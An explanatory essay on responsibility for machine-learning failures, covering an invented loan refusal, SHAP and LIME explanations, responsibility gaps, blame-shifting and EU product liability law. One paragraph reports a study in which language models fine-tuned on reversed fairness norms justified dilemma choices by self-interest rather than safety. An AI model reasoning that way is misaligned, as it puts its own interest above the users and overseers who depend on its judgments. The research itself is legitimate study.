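# Who is responsible when machine learning systems fail, and whether explanations shift that responsibility

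## The people involved in an AI failure and what explanation tools tell them

A machine learning model is a program that learns its rules from data rather than having a programmer write them. Lenders use these models to estimate who will repay, hospitals to decide which patients to help first, and employers to sort job applications. Some of the models' estimates are wrong, and people can lose a loan, a treatment or a job as a result. It is hard to determine who is responsible because so many people contributed to the result: those who collected the data, those who built the model, those who decided to sell it, the organisation that bought it, and the employee who acted on its output. Scholars call this the problem of many hands.

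Over the past decade or so, researchers have built tools that explain individual outputs of a model, partly in the hope that explanations would help identify the people responsible. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that an explanation may instead lead people to blame the software, or the person it harmed, and overlook the company that built it. Both views depend on what the tools compute and on what "responsible" means, which the example of a single refused loan can illustrate.

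### From a credit file to a refusal

In an invented but ordinary case, a lender refuses a woman's application for a car loan. She has never paid late, but her credit file lists three late payments that belong to someone with the same name.

The mistake began at a credit bureau, the data supplier, which matched payment records to people by name and postcode. A software company bought the records to build a model that predicts default, meaning failure to repay. It is the developer, the company that builds a model or AI system. Its data scientist decided how many missed months count as a default, which columns of the file to use and what type of model to train. Its product manager, the employee who decides what a product does and when it ships, chose the release date and recommended refusing anyone whose predicted risk is above a cut-off of 20%. The software company is also the vendor because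 it sells the model, though in other cases a separate firm may sell it.

The lender is the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use on real people or tasks. Its managers bought a model that the developer had trained mostly on credit-card customers, applied it to car loans and kept the vendor's 20% cutoff. A loan officer there saw a score of 34% and clicked "decline", despite having the authority to ask for bank statements. The applicant is the affected person, someone who is subject to the system's decisions or harmed by it. Even she made a choice of sorts, since she could have checked her credit file before applying.

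In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out that the people who frame a task, such as making loan decisions, may hand it to others who choose the model, and that these people may use a ready-made design from another company. Harm can start with the framing, the dataset, or even the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts off the training. Ready-made components involve still more people, since many people work on each one. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can meet, "not an insurmountable epistemological barrier".

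*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organisations, starting from 36 large model providers. These documents do not include private deals and might not mention a small credit-scoring firm, so the map will not identify who was at fault in a given case.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the organisation using a system has to manage its risks but may not know of them. Suppliers either keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons, or have not noticed that they created a risk. The paper proposes dividing responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, with the regulated user still the main responsible party. By that test, the credit bureau bears much of the responsibility because it was in the best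 position to fix the matching. So does the lender, which alone decided to use a credit-card model on car loans. The loan officer bears less, having known the score but nothing about where it came from.

### What "responsible" can mean

People are responsible for an outcome, in the general sense, if it is fitting for them to answer for it, either morally or because of their role. The engineer who wrote the bureau's matching rule may be responsible on moral grounds, and the loan officer may be responsible because her job is to grant and refuse loans. There are also several narrower terms, which may apply to different people.

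Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences ranging from a fine to public embarrassment. This definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Bovens, which is about European public bodies. Bovens holds that without the possibility of consequences, the actor is only providing information. A developer that posts a description of its model online is transparent, but it is not accountable until someone has the standing to question it. In the loan case, the officer is accountable to her manager, the lender to a banking supervisor, and the data scientist to the product manager, but nobody at the software company has to explain anything to the applicant.

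When many people contributed to a failure, a forum such as a court can hold accountable the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member it chooses, or each individual in proportion to what they did. Bovens considers the last option by far the most morally adequate. But it requires the forum to find out who did what, and courts often hold the organisation accountable instead to avoid that work.

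Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. A party that did little wrong can still be liable. Cooper and colleagues note that the accountable or liable party may be the one with a lot of money or a high position in a hierarchy. A court could make the lender pay for the bureau's mismatch, and a contract could then require the vendor to reimburse the lender.

Inside a company, a risk owner is the named person or unit that must manage a risk and answer for it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011, treats it as sound practice for a bank to name the individuals responsible for the key activities in a model's life, from development through validation to monitoring. Under the guidance, a bank should also validate the models it buys, even if the vendor withholds code, data or method. The guidance is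 aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, is not enforceable, and excludes generative AI, but it does cover ordinary models that predict loan default. At the lender, the head of consumer credit might own the risk without having seen the model's code.

Felt responsibility is how responsible a person considers themselves, regardless of the law or other people's views. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) reports interviews with developers who showed a commitment to preventing harm but placed the main responsibility on their users. They saw their own role largely as delivering a product that met expectations. The data scientist in the loan case may well think the same, while the loan officer, who has to sign the refusal letter, feels awful.

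Harm may also occur when nobody has enough knowledge and control to be fairly held responsible for it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

### What the tools compute

When the applicant asks why the lender refused her, the quality of the answer depends first on the model. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) presents one that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years, using three rules about age, sex and earlier offences. On data from one Florida county, it did about as well as COMPAS, a commercial score with more than 130 inputs.

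The developer in the loan case instead used a random forest, which combines so many decision trees that nobody can follow them all. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2020) gives a similar example, in which an invented data scientist called Jane tries interpretable models for loan approval, finds them not accurate enough and moves to a random forest. Rudin disputes that developers usually have to give up interpretability for accuracy when the data has meaningful columns, as a credit file does. A developer who makes Jane's choice needs a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterwards.

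Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced one of the most popular of these methods, SHAP. It borrows from game theory a rule, the Shapley value, for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the gap between the model's average prediction and its prediction for this applicant. The share of input $i$ is

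$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is what the model would predict on average if one knew only the inputs in $S$. The bracket is the change in that average prediction when one also learns $i$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change in the prediction when $i$ is revealed, taken over every order in which the inputs could be revealed one at a time.

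Suppose the model uses only income and late payments. The predicted chance of default is 10% with neither known, 16% with only income known, 22% with only late payments known, and 34% with both known.

| Order of revealing | Income adds | Late payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 16 − 10 = 6 | 34 − 16 = 18 |
| Late payments first | 34 − 22 = 12 | 22 − 10 = 12 |
| Average | 9 | 15 |

So income contributes 9 percentage points and late payments 15, and 10 + 9 + 15 = 34. The order in which the inputs are added matters because they interact. Alone, income adds 6 points and late payments 12, for a total of 18, but together they add 24, and the method splits the extra 6 evenly. One can do this by hand for two inputs, but with fifty there are more than 500 trillion groups $S$ for each input, so the software estimates the values, often by assuming that the inputs are independent, which income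 and late payments probably are not.

The calculation takes the model and the applicant's file as given. It doesn't cover the decisions about which data to buy, where to set the cut-off and what to use the score for, or the people who made them. The three late payments are someone else's, but they still contribute 15 points because the model used them. If the product manager had recommended a cut-off of 35% and the lender had kept it, the applicant would have her loan, but the contributions would still be 9 and 15 points. They would also be the same if the lender had used the score only for credit cards. Even the 10% baseline depends on a choice, since somebody picked the group of people over whom the software averages. Cooper and colleagues argue more generally that being able to interpret a model may be important for finding the people accountable for a harm, but is not sufficient.

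LIME, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, takes another route. The program makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, with some of the entries switched off, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple model to those predictions, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, and counts the copies closest to the original most heavily. Formally, it picks the simple model $g$ that minimises

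$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ matches the real model $f$ around applicant $x$, $\pi_x$ sets how much nearness counts, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The weights in the resulting sum are the explanation. They hold only in the neighbourhood of this applicant, and the same model may treat a richer borrower quite differently.

A list of weights can be very useful to a developer. Ribeiro and colleagues took a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on texts held back from training. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them in the atheism class. If a developer checks the weights before release, they know that something is wrong, which will matter to anyone who later judges the release. In *Explainable Machine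 Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that the usual readers of explanations were the engineers themselves, who used them for debugging. In one case the readers were loan officers, and most of the explanations were not meant for the people the models affected.

Counterfactual explanations are meant for people affected by a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) defines them as statements of how the inputs would have had to differ, ideally as little as possible, for the result to change. For example, an applicant who earns £30,000 is told that they would have got the loan if they earned £45,000. Such a statement should help the person understand the decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. SHAP does not provide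 these statements, so in Belle and Papantonis's example, Jane uses other tools when her colleagues at the bank ask what salary would turn a refusal into an approval.

The explanation "you would have got the loan if your file had shown no late payments" is very useful to the woman with the mistaken file, because she knows that she has never paid late. She can dispute the record, which leads her to the bureau. The explanation helps her find who should answer for the error, but only because she adds a fact that the model lacked. If the lender had instead told her what income would have been enough, she would have concluded that she ought to earn more. Both statements can be true of the same model. Wachter and colleagues recognise that there are usually several counterfactuals and suggest that giving a range of them may be more helpful. If the applicant gets only one, whoever selects it influences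 whether she looks for the fault in the file or in herself.

### Three meanings of "shifting the burden"

People who claim that explanations shift responsibility may mean who pays, who is blamed or who feels responsible, and each of these can shift without the others. For example, a court could make the lender pay the whole cost while newspaper readers blame the algorithm and the data scientist feels no further responsibility after adding an explanation screen.

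Who must prove what and who must pay are legal questions, so the evidence is in statutes, judgments, contracts and insurance policies rather than opinion polls. The side with the burden of proof must establish a fact or lose on that point. If the applicant has to prove that the lender was careless, an explanation that names the late payments may help her start a case, but the lender may use the same explanation in its defence if it has to prove that it took care.

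Researchers can test whom people blame by describing the same harm with and without an explanation of the model's output, then asking who is responsible. Some use mock jurors. The worry that Lima and colleagues raise is largely a prediction about such judgements. Participants read short scenarios and have nothing at stake, so their answers are weak evidence of what a court would order.

Evidence about who feels responsible comes from interviews and surveys of people who build AI products, and from experiments with people who act on a model's advice. Most of it is self-reported. A loan officer may say she feels fully responsible for every refusal and still accept whatever the model recommends, so the more informative studies also record what people do, such as whether she reopens the file before confirming a decision.

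## Philosophical arguments about explanation and responsibility

Surveys and court records can show who paid for a harm, whom others blamed and who felt responsible, but not who ought to be held responsible. Philosophers work on that question, and an early worry in their debate about machine learning was that nobody ought to be held responsible for some harms.

### Knowledge and control

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the ordinary idea of fairness that people are responsible for what they do only if they know the relevant facts (the knowledge condition) and can freely choose between alternatives in light of them (the control condition).

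An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do, which passes control from the manufacturer to the owner. Candles have no manual, but everyone knows what they do, so someone who burns down the house while using one properly is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no buyer expects a candle to explode.

Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement. In a conventional program, or an older expert system that stores its knowledge as written rules, a programmer can find the rule behind an error and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as many numerical weights. People can test how the network behaves, but they cannot read what it has learned or see what it has missed.

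Manufacturers lose even more control if a machine keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings in that building. The manufacturer also could not have removed all such errors beforehand, because the elevator learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible, and that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

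The argument is weaker for machines that stop learning before they are sold. The random forest in the loan case gives the same file the same score until somebody retrains it, and the developer can test it on thousands of old applications before selling it. Anyone who has worked with credit files could have predicted that some would contain other people's debts, though not that this particular woman would be refused.

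Matthias accepts that the elevator company may be responsible for selling the product without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate point. For a loan model, it is arguably the main point. Matthias also objects that a statistic about how well elevators usually perform does not guarantee against errors, and so does not establish who is responsible for a particular error. That is true, but a company that knows a model's error rate and sells the model anyway has chosen to expose people to the risk of error.

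### Whether an explanation restores control

If the responsibility gap comes partly from a lack of knowledge, explanations should narrow it. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, sets out the reasoning behind many calls for explainable AI. Someone who knows why an algorithm reached a decision can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule it. That person then has "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons, and can fairly take responsibility. On this account, the explanation is for the person using the system. A loan officer, unlike most applicants, can judge whether a certain ratio of debt to income justifies a refusal.

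Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) defend a version of this view in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. In their example, hiring software ranks April, a Black woman, last for a management job, perhaps because of her race and gender. If the software rejects her automatically, there may be nobody to blame, since the people who built it are indirectly responsible only if they could have foreseen the discrimination. Baum and colleagues therefore want a human, the personnel manager Herbert, to make the decision. But if Herbert sees only the ranking, he may be responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her, because he didn't know he was doing so. He needs to see the reasons behind the ranking to be responsible for the discrimination too.

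The argument depends on Herbert's power to ignore the ranking. People could inspect and correct the rules in Matthias's expert systems, but a post-hoc explanation only lets them do some of the inspecting. A loan officer who reads that late payments added 15 points to a score can ask for bank statements, if her employer gives her the time. She cannot retrain the model or repair the bureau's matching rule, so the next applicant who is wrongly matched with someone else's late payments will get the same bad score. The applicant cannot even overrule the refusal of her own loan. The data scientist could change the model, but the product manager decides whether the new version ships. Explanations are therefore most useful to people who already have some power over the decision. They also do little to address Matthias's complaint that nobody can predict what the machine will do, because a list of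 what contributed to one applicant's score is a poor guide to how the model will treat another applicant.

Robbins rejects a general requirement that AI be explainable. Robbins argues that people can check an explanation only if they already know which considerations are acceptable, and that a programmer could then write those considerations into an ordinary program without machine learning. Robbins would keep machine learning for decisions that need no explanation, such as flagging possible cardiac arrests during emergency calls. One system does this with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and is 30 seconds faster on average.

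This overstates the difficulty. A loan officer can tell that race is a bad reason for a refusal without knowing exactly how much income should count against debt. People can often recognise a bad reason even when they could not list all the good ones and their proper weights, so an explanation can still help them stop some bad decisions.

### How explanations could move blame

Lima and colleagues think explanations could leave people more confused about who is responsible. They start from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of blame, which holds that blaming people means responding to the reasons they acted on when those reasons violate what they owe to others. A system that displays what look like reasons for its decisions will therefore look like something people can blame.

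Lima and colleagues add two findings from psychology. People assign more blame for acts that seem intentional, and an act seems intentional when it is done for reasons. People also blame those who seem able to prevent a harm, and they tend to place too much trust in systems that explain themselves. The refused applicant may end up angry with the model, which cannot feel guilty or compensate her.

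Explanations may also make the affected person seem to be in control. Meaningful human control requires, among other things, that somebody understand what the system can do and what its effects are. Counterfactual explanations are supposed to give affected people some of this understanding and show them how to get a better result, so an onlooker might decide that a rejected loan applicant had her chance. Lima and colleagues argue that this control is mostly an illusion. For example, a bank that tells an applicant she had too little collateral hasn't given her information she can use.

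Companies can exploit both mistakes because they choose which explanation people see. They can stress what "the algorithm" decided, or what the applicant should have done differently. Lima and colleagues borrow the term "agency laundering" for using an algorithm to distance oneself from a morally suspect act. A company might also adopt explanations voluntarily to prevent regulation. Courts could ignore public opinion and hold the company responsible anyway, but Lima and colleagues expect a backlash against laws that depart too far from it.

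Companies plainly choose which explanations to give, but the evidence that explanations lead people to put more blame on software was indirect in 2022. The studies that Lima and colleagues cite found that people blame AI systems that cause harm, whether or not the systems explain themselves. The claim that explanations add to this blame was an inference, which experimenters have since tested. The effect probably also depends on the kind of explanation, since a chatbot's "I declined this because…" looks much more like somebody's reasons than a bar chart of SHAP values does.

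People may still be responsible for an AI system's decision even when the system gives a written justification for it. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, treat the AI system as a "proxy actor" whose justifications auditors can examine, but state that this does not make it a moral agent. They further trained three language models either on everyday norms about fairness and cheating, taken from a dataset that draws on Reddit forums, or on reversed versions of those norms. They then gave the models 100 dilemmas, such as whether to reveal a secret that a user was keeping from a partner. Models trained on the reversed norms tended to justify their choices by self-interest rather than safety, although written instructions could suppress or bring out this pattern.

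An auditor who read such justifications would have good reason to ask who chose the training data and who wrote the instructions. Nguyen and colleagues could connect the justifications to the training data because they had picked it themselves, but an outsider would need the company's records to do so.

Lima and colleagues recommend that developers ask, before building a system, whether its decisions need post-hoc explanations at all. Developers should prefer interpretable models because their staff can understand these both during development and after a decision. If post-hoc explanations are needed, developers should test them with users and affected people, and avoid presenting the software as an agent. The explanation could even state that the system has no intentions.

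Lima and colleagues doubt that companies will do enough of this voluntarily, so they want the law to set out the duties of developers, users and affected people in advance. They criticised the draft EU AI Act for letting companies assess their own compliance. They do not think developers should always be solely responsible, since a user may misuse a system in ways nobody could have foreseen.

The original argument still partly applies to interpretable models. A rule such as "Refuse anyone with three late payments" looks even more like a reason than a SHAP value does, so people might blame that model too. But a simple rule makes it hard for the software company to claim that nobody there could have known how the model worked. Regulation would do more, because it could make the company answer for the harm regardless of whom the public blamed.

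### Four barriers to accountability

Software companies were avoiding responsibility long before explanation methods such as SHAP existed. Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) described four barriers to accountability: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restated these barriers for machine learning.

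The problem of many hands arises even inside a single company, where no one person makes all the decisions and separate teams build separate parts. The product may also depend on hardware with its own faults, and using ready-made machine learning models involves still more people.

An explanation of a refused loan can help the applicant trace an error to the credit bureau, but if the fault lay in how the data scientist defined default, a SHAP chart could look normal. A record of who decided what would be more useful, and Lima and colleagues recommend keeping one from when an organisation commissions a system through any later investigation.

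Bugs become a barrier to accountability when people accept them as inevitable, in Nissenbaum's words as a "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". Inevitability is a more plausible excuse for machine learning than for ordinary software, because every statistical model makes some mistakes. A developer who promises that a skin-cancer detector is 94% accurate can describe any missed cancer as one of the expected errors.

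Explanations help most with this barrier, the view that bugs are inevitable. Cooper and colleagues point out that a new debugging tool can turn an "inevitable" bug into a negligent one. Without LIME, the developers of the program that relied on the word "Posting" might have blamed its later failures on chance. Once an easy check can find a flaw, a developer who never ran it is harder to excuse. Errors that leave no odd pattern in the explanations will still be blamed on chance.

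Nissenbaum likens blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helped to cause the death but had no intentions. Cooper and colleagues describe a mathematical version of this scapegoating, in which engineers respond to a missed tumour by saying that the system is performing within its guaranteed error rate, as though nobody had decided that the rate was acceptable. Engineers can also blame chance, because changing the order of the training examples can change how well a model detects tumours. An explanation of one output does not show who accepted the error rate or why they trained the model only once. If Lima and colleagues are right, such an explanation may encourage people to blame the computer even more.

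Ownership without liability means that companies claim strong property rights in their software while using licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what it does. Some also cite trade secrets when independent auditors ask to examine their systems. Explanations don't change this, because a vendor can supply a SHAP chart with every score and still keep its disclaimer and its trade secrets. Removing this barrier requires a change in contracts or the law. Cooper and colleagues favour requiring whoever is best placed to prevent a harm to pay for it, even without proof of fault.

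### The loan officer and the data scientist

Companies can also blame the person using the system, as Cooper and colleagues say happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) named people in this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. The person closest to an automated system similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company that made it.

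The loan officer is in that position, and an explanation could make things worse for her, because her employer can point out that the reasons were on her screen when she clicked "decline". Whether this is fair depends on what she could have done about them. If she has three minutes for each file and a manager who complains when she overrides the model, the explanation gives her knowledge but little control, and she meets only half of Matthias's test.

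Data scientists are further from the harm and have better excuses. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) says that the individuals who build AI are central to the business, yet their industry hardly treats them as moral agents, a contradiction it calls morally unjustifiable. In the studies it reviews, these individuals see themselves as responsible for more than their job description, but their workplaces often make it hard to act on this. They also lack a strong professional community that could scrutinise their choices.

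The usual excuse when many hands are involved is "I only built one piece". This does limit what the data scientist in the loan case has to answer for, since the lender decided to use the model on car loans and the product manager picked the release date. But the data scientist decided how many missed months count as a default, and other people's involvement doesn't excuse a bad definition. Similarly, "My manager told me to ship it" shows that the data scientist had little control over the release, but not that they couldn't object.

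### What the reader of an explanation knew

Lima and colleagues worry that explanations could take responsibility away from developers. But explanations can also increase developers' responsibility, because a developer who has seen a flaw through an explanation can no longer claim not to have known about it.

Suppose that, before the release, the data scientist runs SHAP on a sample of refused applicants and finds a 25-year-old man whose score depends almost entirely on late payments dated to when he was nine. The data scientist reports the problem, but the product manager ships the model on schedule anyway. The product manager knew that the model was scoring people on other people's debts and had the power to delay it. That meets both of Matthias's conditions, so there is no responsibility gap. Without the SHAP check, everyone at the company might have truthfully said that they didn't know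 about the problem.

The risk of creating such evidence also gives companies an incentive not to look.

A developer that never runs the check won't find the nine-year-old's debts. But ignorance is a poor excuse for people who had a duty to find out, and that duty grows as such checks become easy and routine.

A company may produce thousands of explanations that nobody reads, so proving what the product manager knew requires a dated record of who opened the results and what they did next. A check that finds nothing can also protect a careless developer. SHAP would not have revealed that the 20% cut-off was too strict, but the company could still tell a critic that it had examined the model before release.

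### Answering for a decision and deserving blame for it

Matthias notes that calling people responsible can mean either that they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or that they are fair targets for reactions such as resentment and praise. Philosophers often call these answerability and blameworthiness. For example, a surgeon whose patient dies despite excellent care owes the family an explanation but deserves no blame.

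Even when nobody is to blame for a failure, someone may still have to answer to the person affected. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend "strict moral answerability" for people who put AI agents to work. Their example is a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She cannot check each one without losing the benefit of the agent, but she can set its rules beforehand and inspect its logs afterwards. They argue that because she could take these precautions, she must answer for what the agent does even when she is not at fault. By the same reasoning, Matthias's elevator company would owe the stranded executive an explanation of why it sold an elevator that learns by making mistakes, whether or not the company was to blame for the failure.

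*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the problem more finely, into four gaps. According to 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, the first gap concerns whom to blame for a mistake. The second concerns why a system took a decision and who played a part in it. The third concerns whether public bodies can explain their automated decisions, and the fourth whether the people who build and use AI understand its effects and their own role. Post-hoc explanations help mainly with the first part of the second gap, why a system took a decision.

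Explanations help with answerability more than with blameworthiness, and even then only partly. SHAP can show that late payments raised an applicant's score by 15 points, but a lender that answers for refusing her must also defend treating those payments as a good reason, and reconsider if she shows that they were not hers. Explanations matter for blame mostly as evidence of what somebody knew.

Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Hidden Risks*, describe "hermeneutic harm", which people suffer when they cannot make sense of what has happened to them. They think explainable AI could reduce this harm in some cases, but that it would persist even if no system were a black box. The refused applicant could follow every step of the model's calculation and still not understand why the bureau matched people by name and postcode, or why nobody at the lender called her before refusing the loan.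 The people who made those choices would have to explain them to her.

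## Liability law and the burden of proof

The people who made those choices may owe the applicant an explanation, but a court hearing a claim for compensation decides only who pays and which side has to prove what. It may order a company to pay even though the company did nothing wrong, or reject a claim from someone the company plainly wronged if she cannot prove how the harm came about.

### Carelessness, defects and employers

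Many claims for compensation rest on negligence, which means harming someone through a lack of reasonable care. The injured person normally has to prove that the defendant was careless, that she suffered damage, and that the carelessness caused it. What counts as careless depends on what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen and done. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as an inequality in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution for which

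$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of harm without it, and $L$ is the size of the loss.

A hypothetical company sells an app that uses a machine learning model to recommend how much insulin people with diabetes should inject. Checking for faulty readings from the glucose sensor would cost the company $30,000. Without the check, there is a 10% chance that someone will take an overdose that costs $2 million in treatment and lost earnings. The expected loss is $200,000, so the company should have paid for the check. Judges seldom calculate this explicitly. The two sides would mostly argue about the 10% figure, since a company is careless only about dangers it knew of or should have known of.

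This makes negligence hard to apply to opaque models. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites legal scholar Andrew Selbst's proposal that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the AI is explainable or transparent. A developer could then escape liability because nobody could have predicted the mistake. The outcome depends largely on how narrowly a court describes the danger. Nobody could foresee that the app would recommend 11 units to a particular man one evening, but sensor makers know that sensors fail. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate for AI agents if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to other people. Under negligence, people harmed despite that care would get no compensation from the company.

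Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm that a defective product causes, however careful its staff were. The injured person has to prove a defect rather than carelessness, which is often easier. But a product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and one wrong dose might not prove that. In much of the United States, the test for a defective design is close to negligence because it depends on whether a safer design was reasonably available. American courts have also not settled when software counts as a product.

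An employer is also liable for harm that its staff carelessly cause in the course of their work, which lawyers call vicarious liability. If a data scientist carelessly writes code that ignores sensor faults and a patient is harmed as a result, the company must compensate the patient even if its directors hired well and supervised closely.

### Why the data scientist rarely pays

The company has more money than the data scientist and usually has insurance. The patient may not know who wrote the code, and he usually doesn't need to find out if he sues the company. A data scientist employed by the company normally can't be sued under product liability, because the company puts the product on the market.

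Some people who build models have no employer to protect them. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide for small Austrian businesses, gives the example of a one-person firm that sells a costing app to joiners. Its owner counts as a manufacturer under the new EU rules. A freelance data scientist who sells a model under her own name would also count as one.

In common-law countries such as England, a careless employee is also personally liable, alongside the employer, though claimants seldom have a reason to pursue both. In theory, the employer can recover the money from the employee. In 1957 the House of Lords allowed this against a lorry driver who had reversed into his father, but British insurers later agreed among themselves to bring such claims only for collusion or wilful misconduct. German labour courts protect employees more directly. An employee owes the employer nothing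 for slight carelessness and usually only part of the loss for ordinary carelessness.

That protection weakens or disappears when someone acts deliberately. A product manager who tells a hospital that the app passed a test it had failed may be personally liable for deceit. Regulators can also pursue individuals. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that the UK's financial rules explicitly place responsibility on the people who are supposed to foresee risks and devise controls. A senior manager at a British lender might therefore be fined over a badly controlled credit model, but an applicant who was refused credit would not receive the money.

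### How developers and deployers divide liability

Deployers may not know a model's limitations, and developers do not know how customers will use it, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out. Some risks arise only when parts from different suppliers interact, so no single company could have foreseen them.

Negligence law roughly follows this division of knowledge. The developer of the insulin app should test it with faulty sensors. A hospital that gives the app to its patients should check that it suits them, train its nurses and act on complaints. If both are careless, a court can hold both liable.

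Product liability puts more of the cost on developers. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products, and it treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A hospital that only uses the app is not a manufacturer, but it becomes one if it puts its own name on the app, or if it substantially modifies the app without the developer's consent and then puts it to use. Suppose the developer designed the model for people managing their diabetes at home, and the hospital retrains it for intensive care without the developer's consent. That changes the purpose and probably raises the risk, so the hospital would be liable as a manufacturer. If the developer had agreed to the retraining, the developer would remain liable.

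When several companies are liable for the same harm, the patient can collect the whole amount from any of them and leave them to settle their shares among themselves. If the app failed because of a defective sensor that its developer had approved, he can claim from either the developer or the sensor's manufacturer.

The developer owes the patient the same amount even if a nurse also made a mistake when she confirmed the dose. This helps the employees whom Elish called moral crumple zones, because blaming them no longer saves the developer money in the patient's claim. The developer may still try to recover a share from the hospital under national law. However, the patient's own carelessness can reduce his compensation or rule it out.

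The directive also partly removes the barrier that Nissenbaum called ownership without liability. A software licence that disclaims responsibility has no effect on an injured person's claim. Companies can still divide the cost between themselves by contract.

### What the new EU rules cover

Januschewsky explains that lawyers disputed whether software was a product under the old rules, which date from 1985. The new rules treat it as one, whether people install it on a phone or use it over the internet. Information is not a product, so the wrong payment records in the loan case would not be covered. The rules do not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software.

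Developers who keep control of their software after the sale remain liable for later defects caused by their own updates or by their failure to supply a necessary safety update. According to the recitals of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for the harm it causes. Someone injured by a learning machine may therefore still be compensated despite Matthias's responsibility gap, regardless of who is to blame.

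The executive stranded by Matthias's elevator would still get nothing, because he only missed a meeting. The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that is not used professionally. Januschewsky points out that claimants no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage. But people cannot claim for purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination on their own. The woman who was refused a car loan because of somebody else's late payments therefore cannot use these rules against the software company. Negligence law in many countries also restricts compensation for purely financial loss.

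The new rules apply to products first placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products launched after that date, and the old rules covered only those launched before it, so neither would have applied to a product launched on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 fixed this. Older products stay under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring them under the new ones. Continuous learning by an AI system can count as such a modification.

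An EU directive needs national legislation, and many countries are late. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer 2026. Twelve other countries had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October. Januschewsky found on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament, though the justice ministry had consulted on a draft. The delay matters to patients because they generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. National judges must read existing law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, but that may not be enough to create a new presumption.

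### Disclosure and presumptions

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive helps by giving the injured person access to the company's evidence and letting judges presume some facts until the company disproves them.

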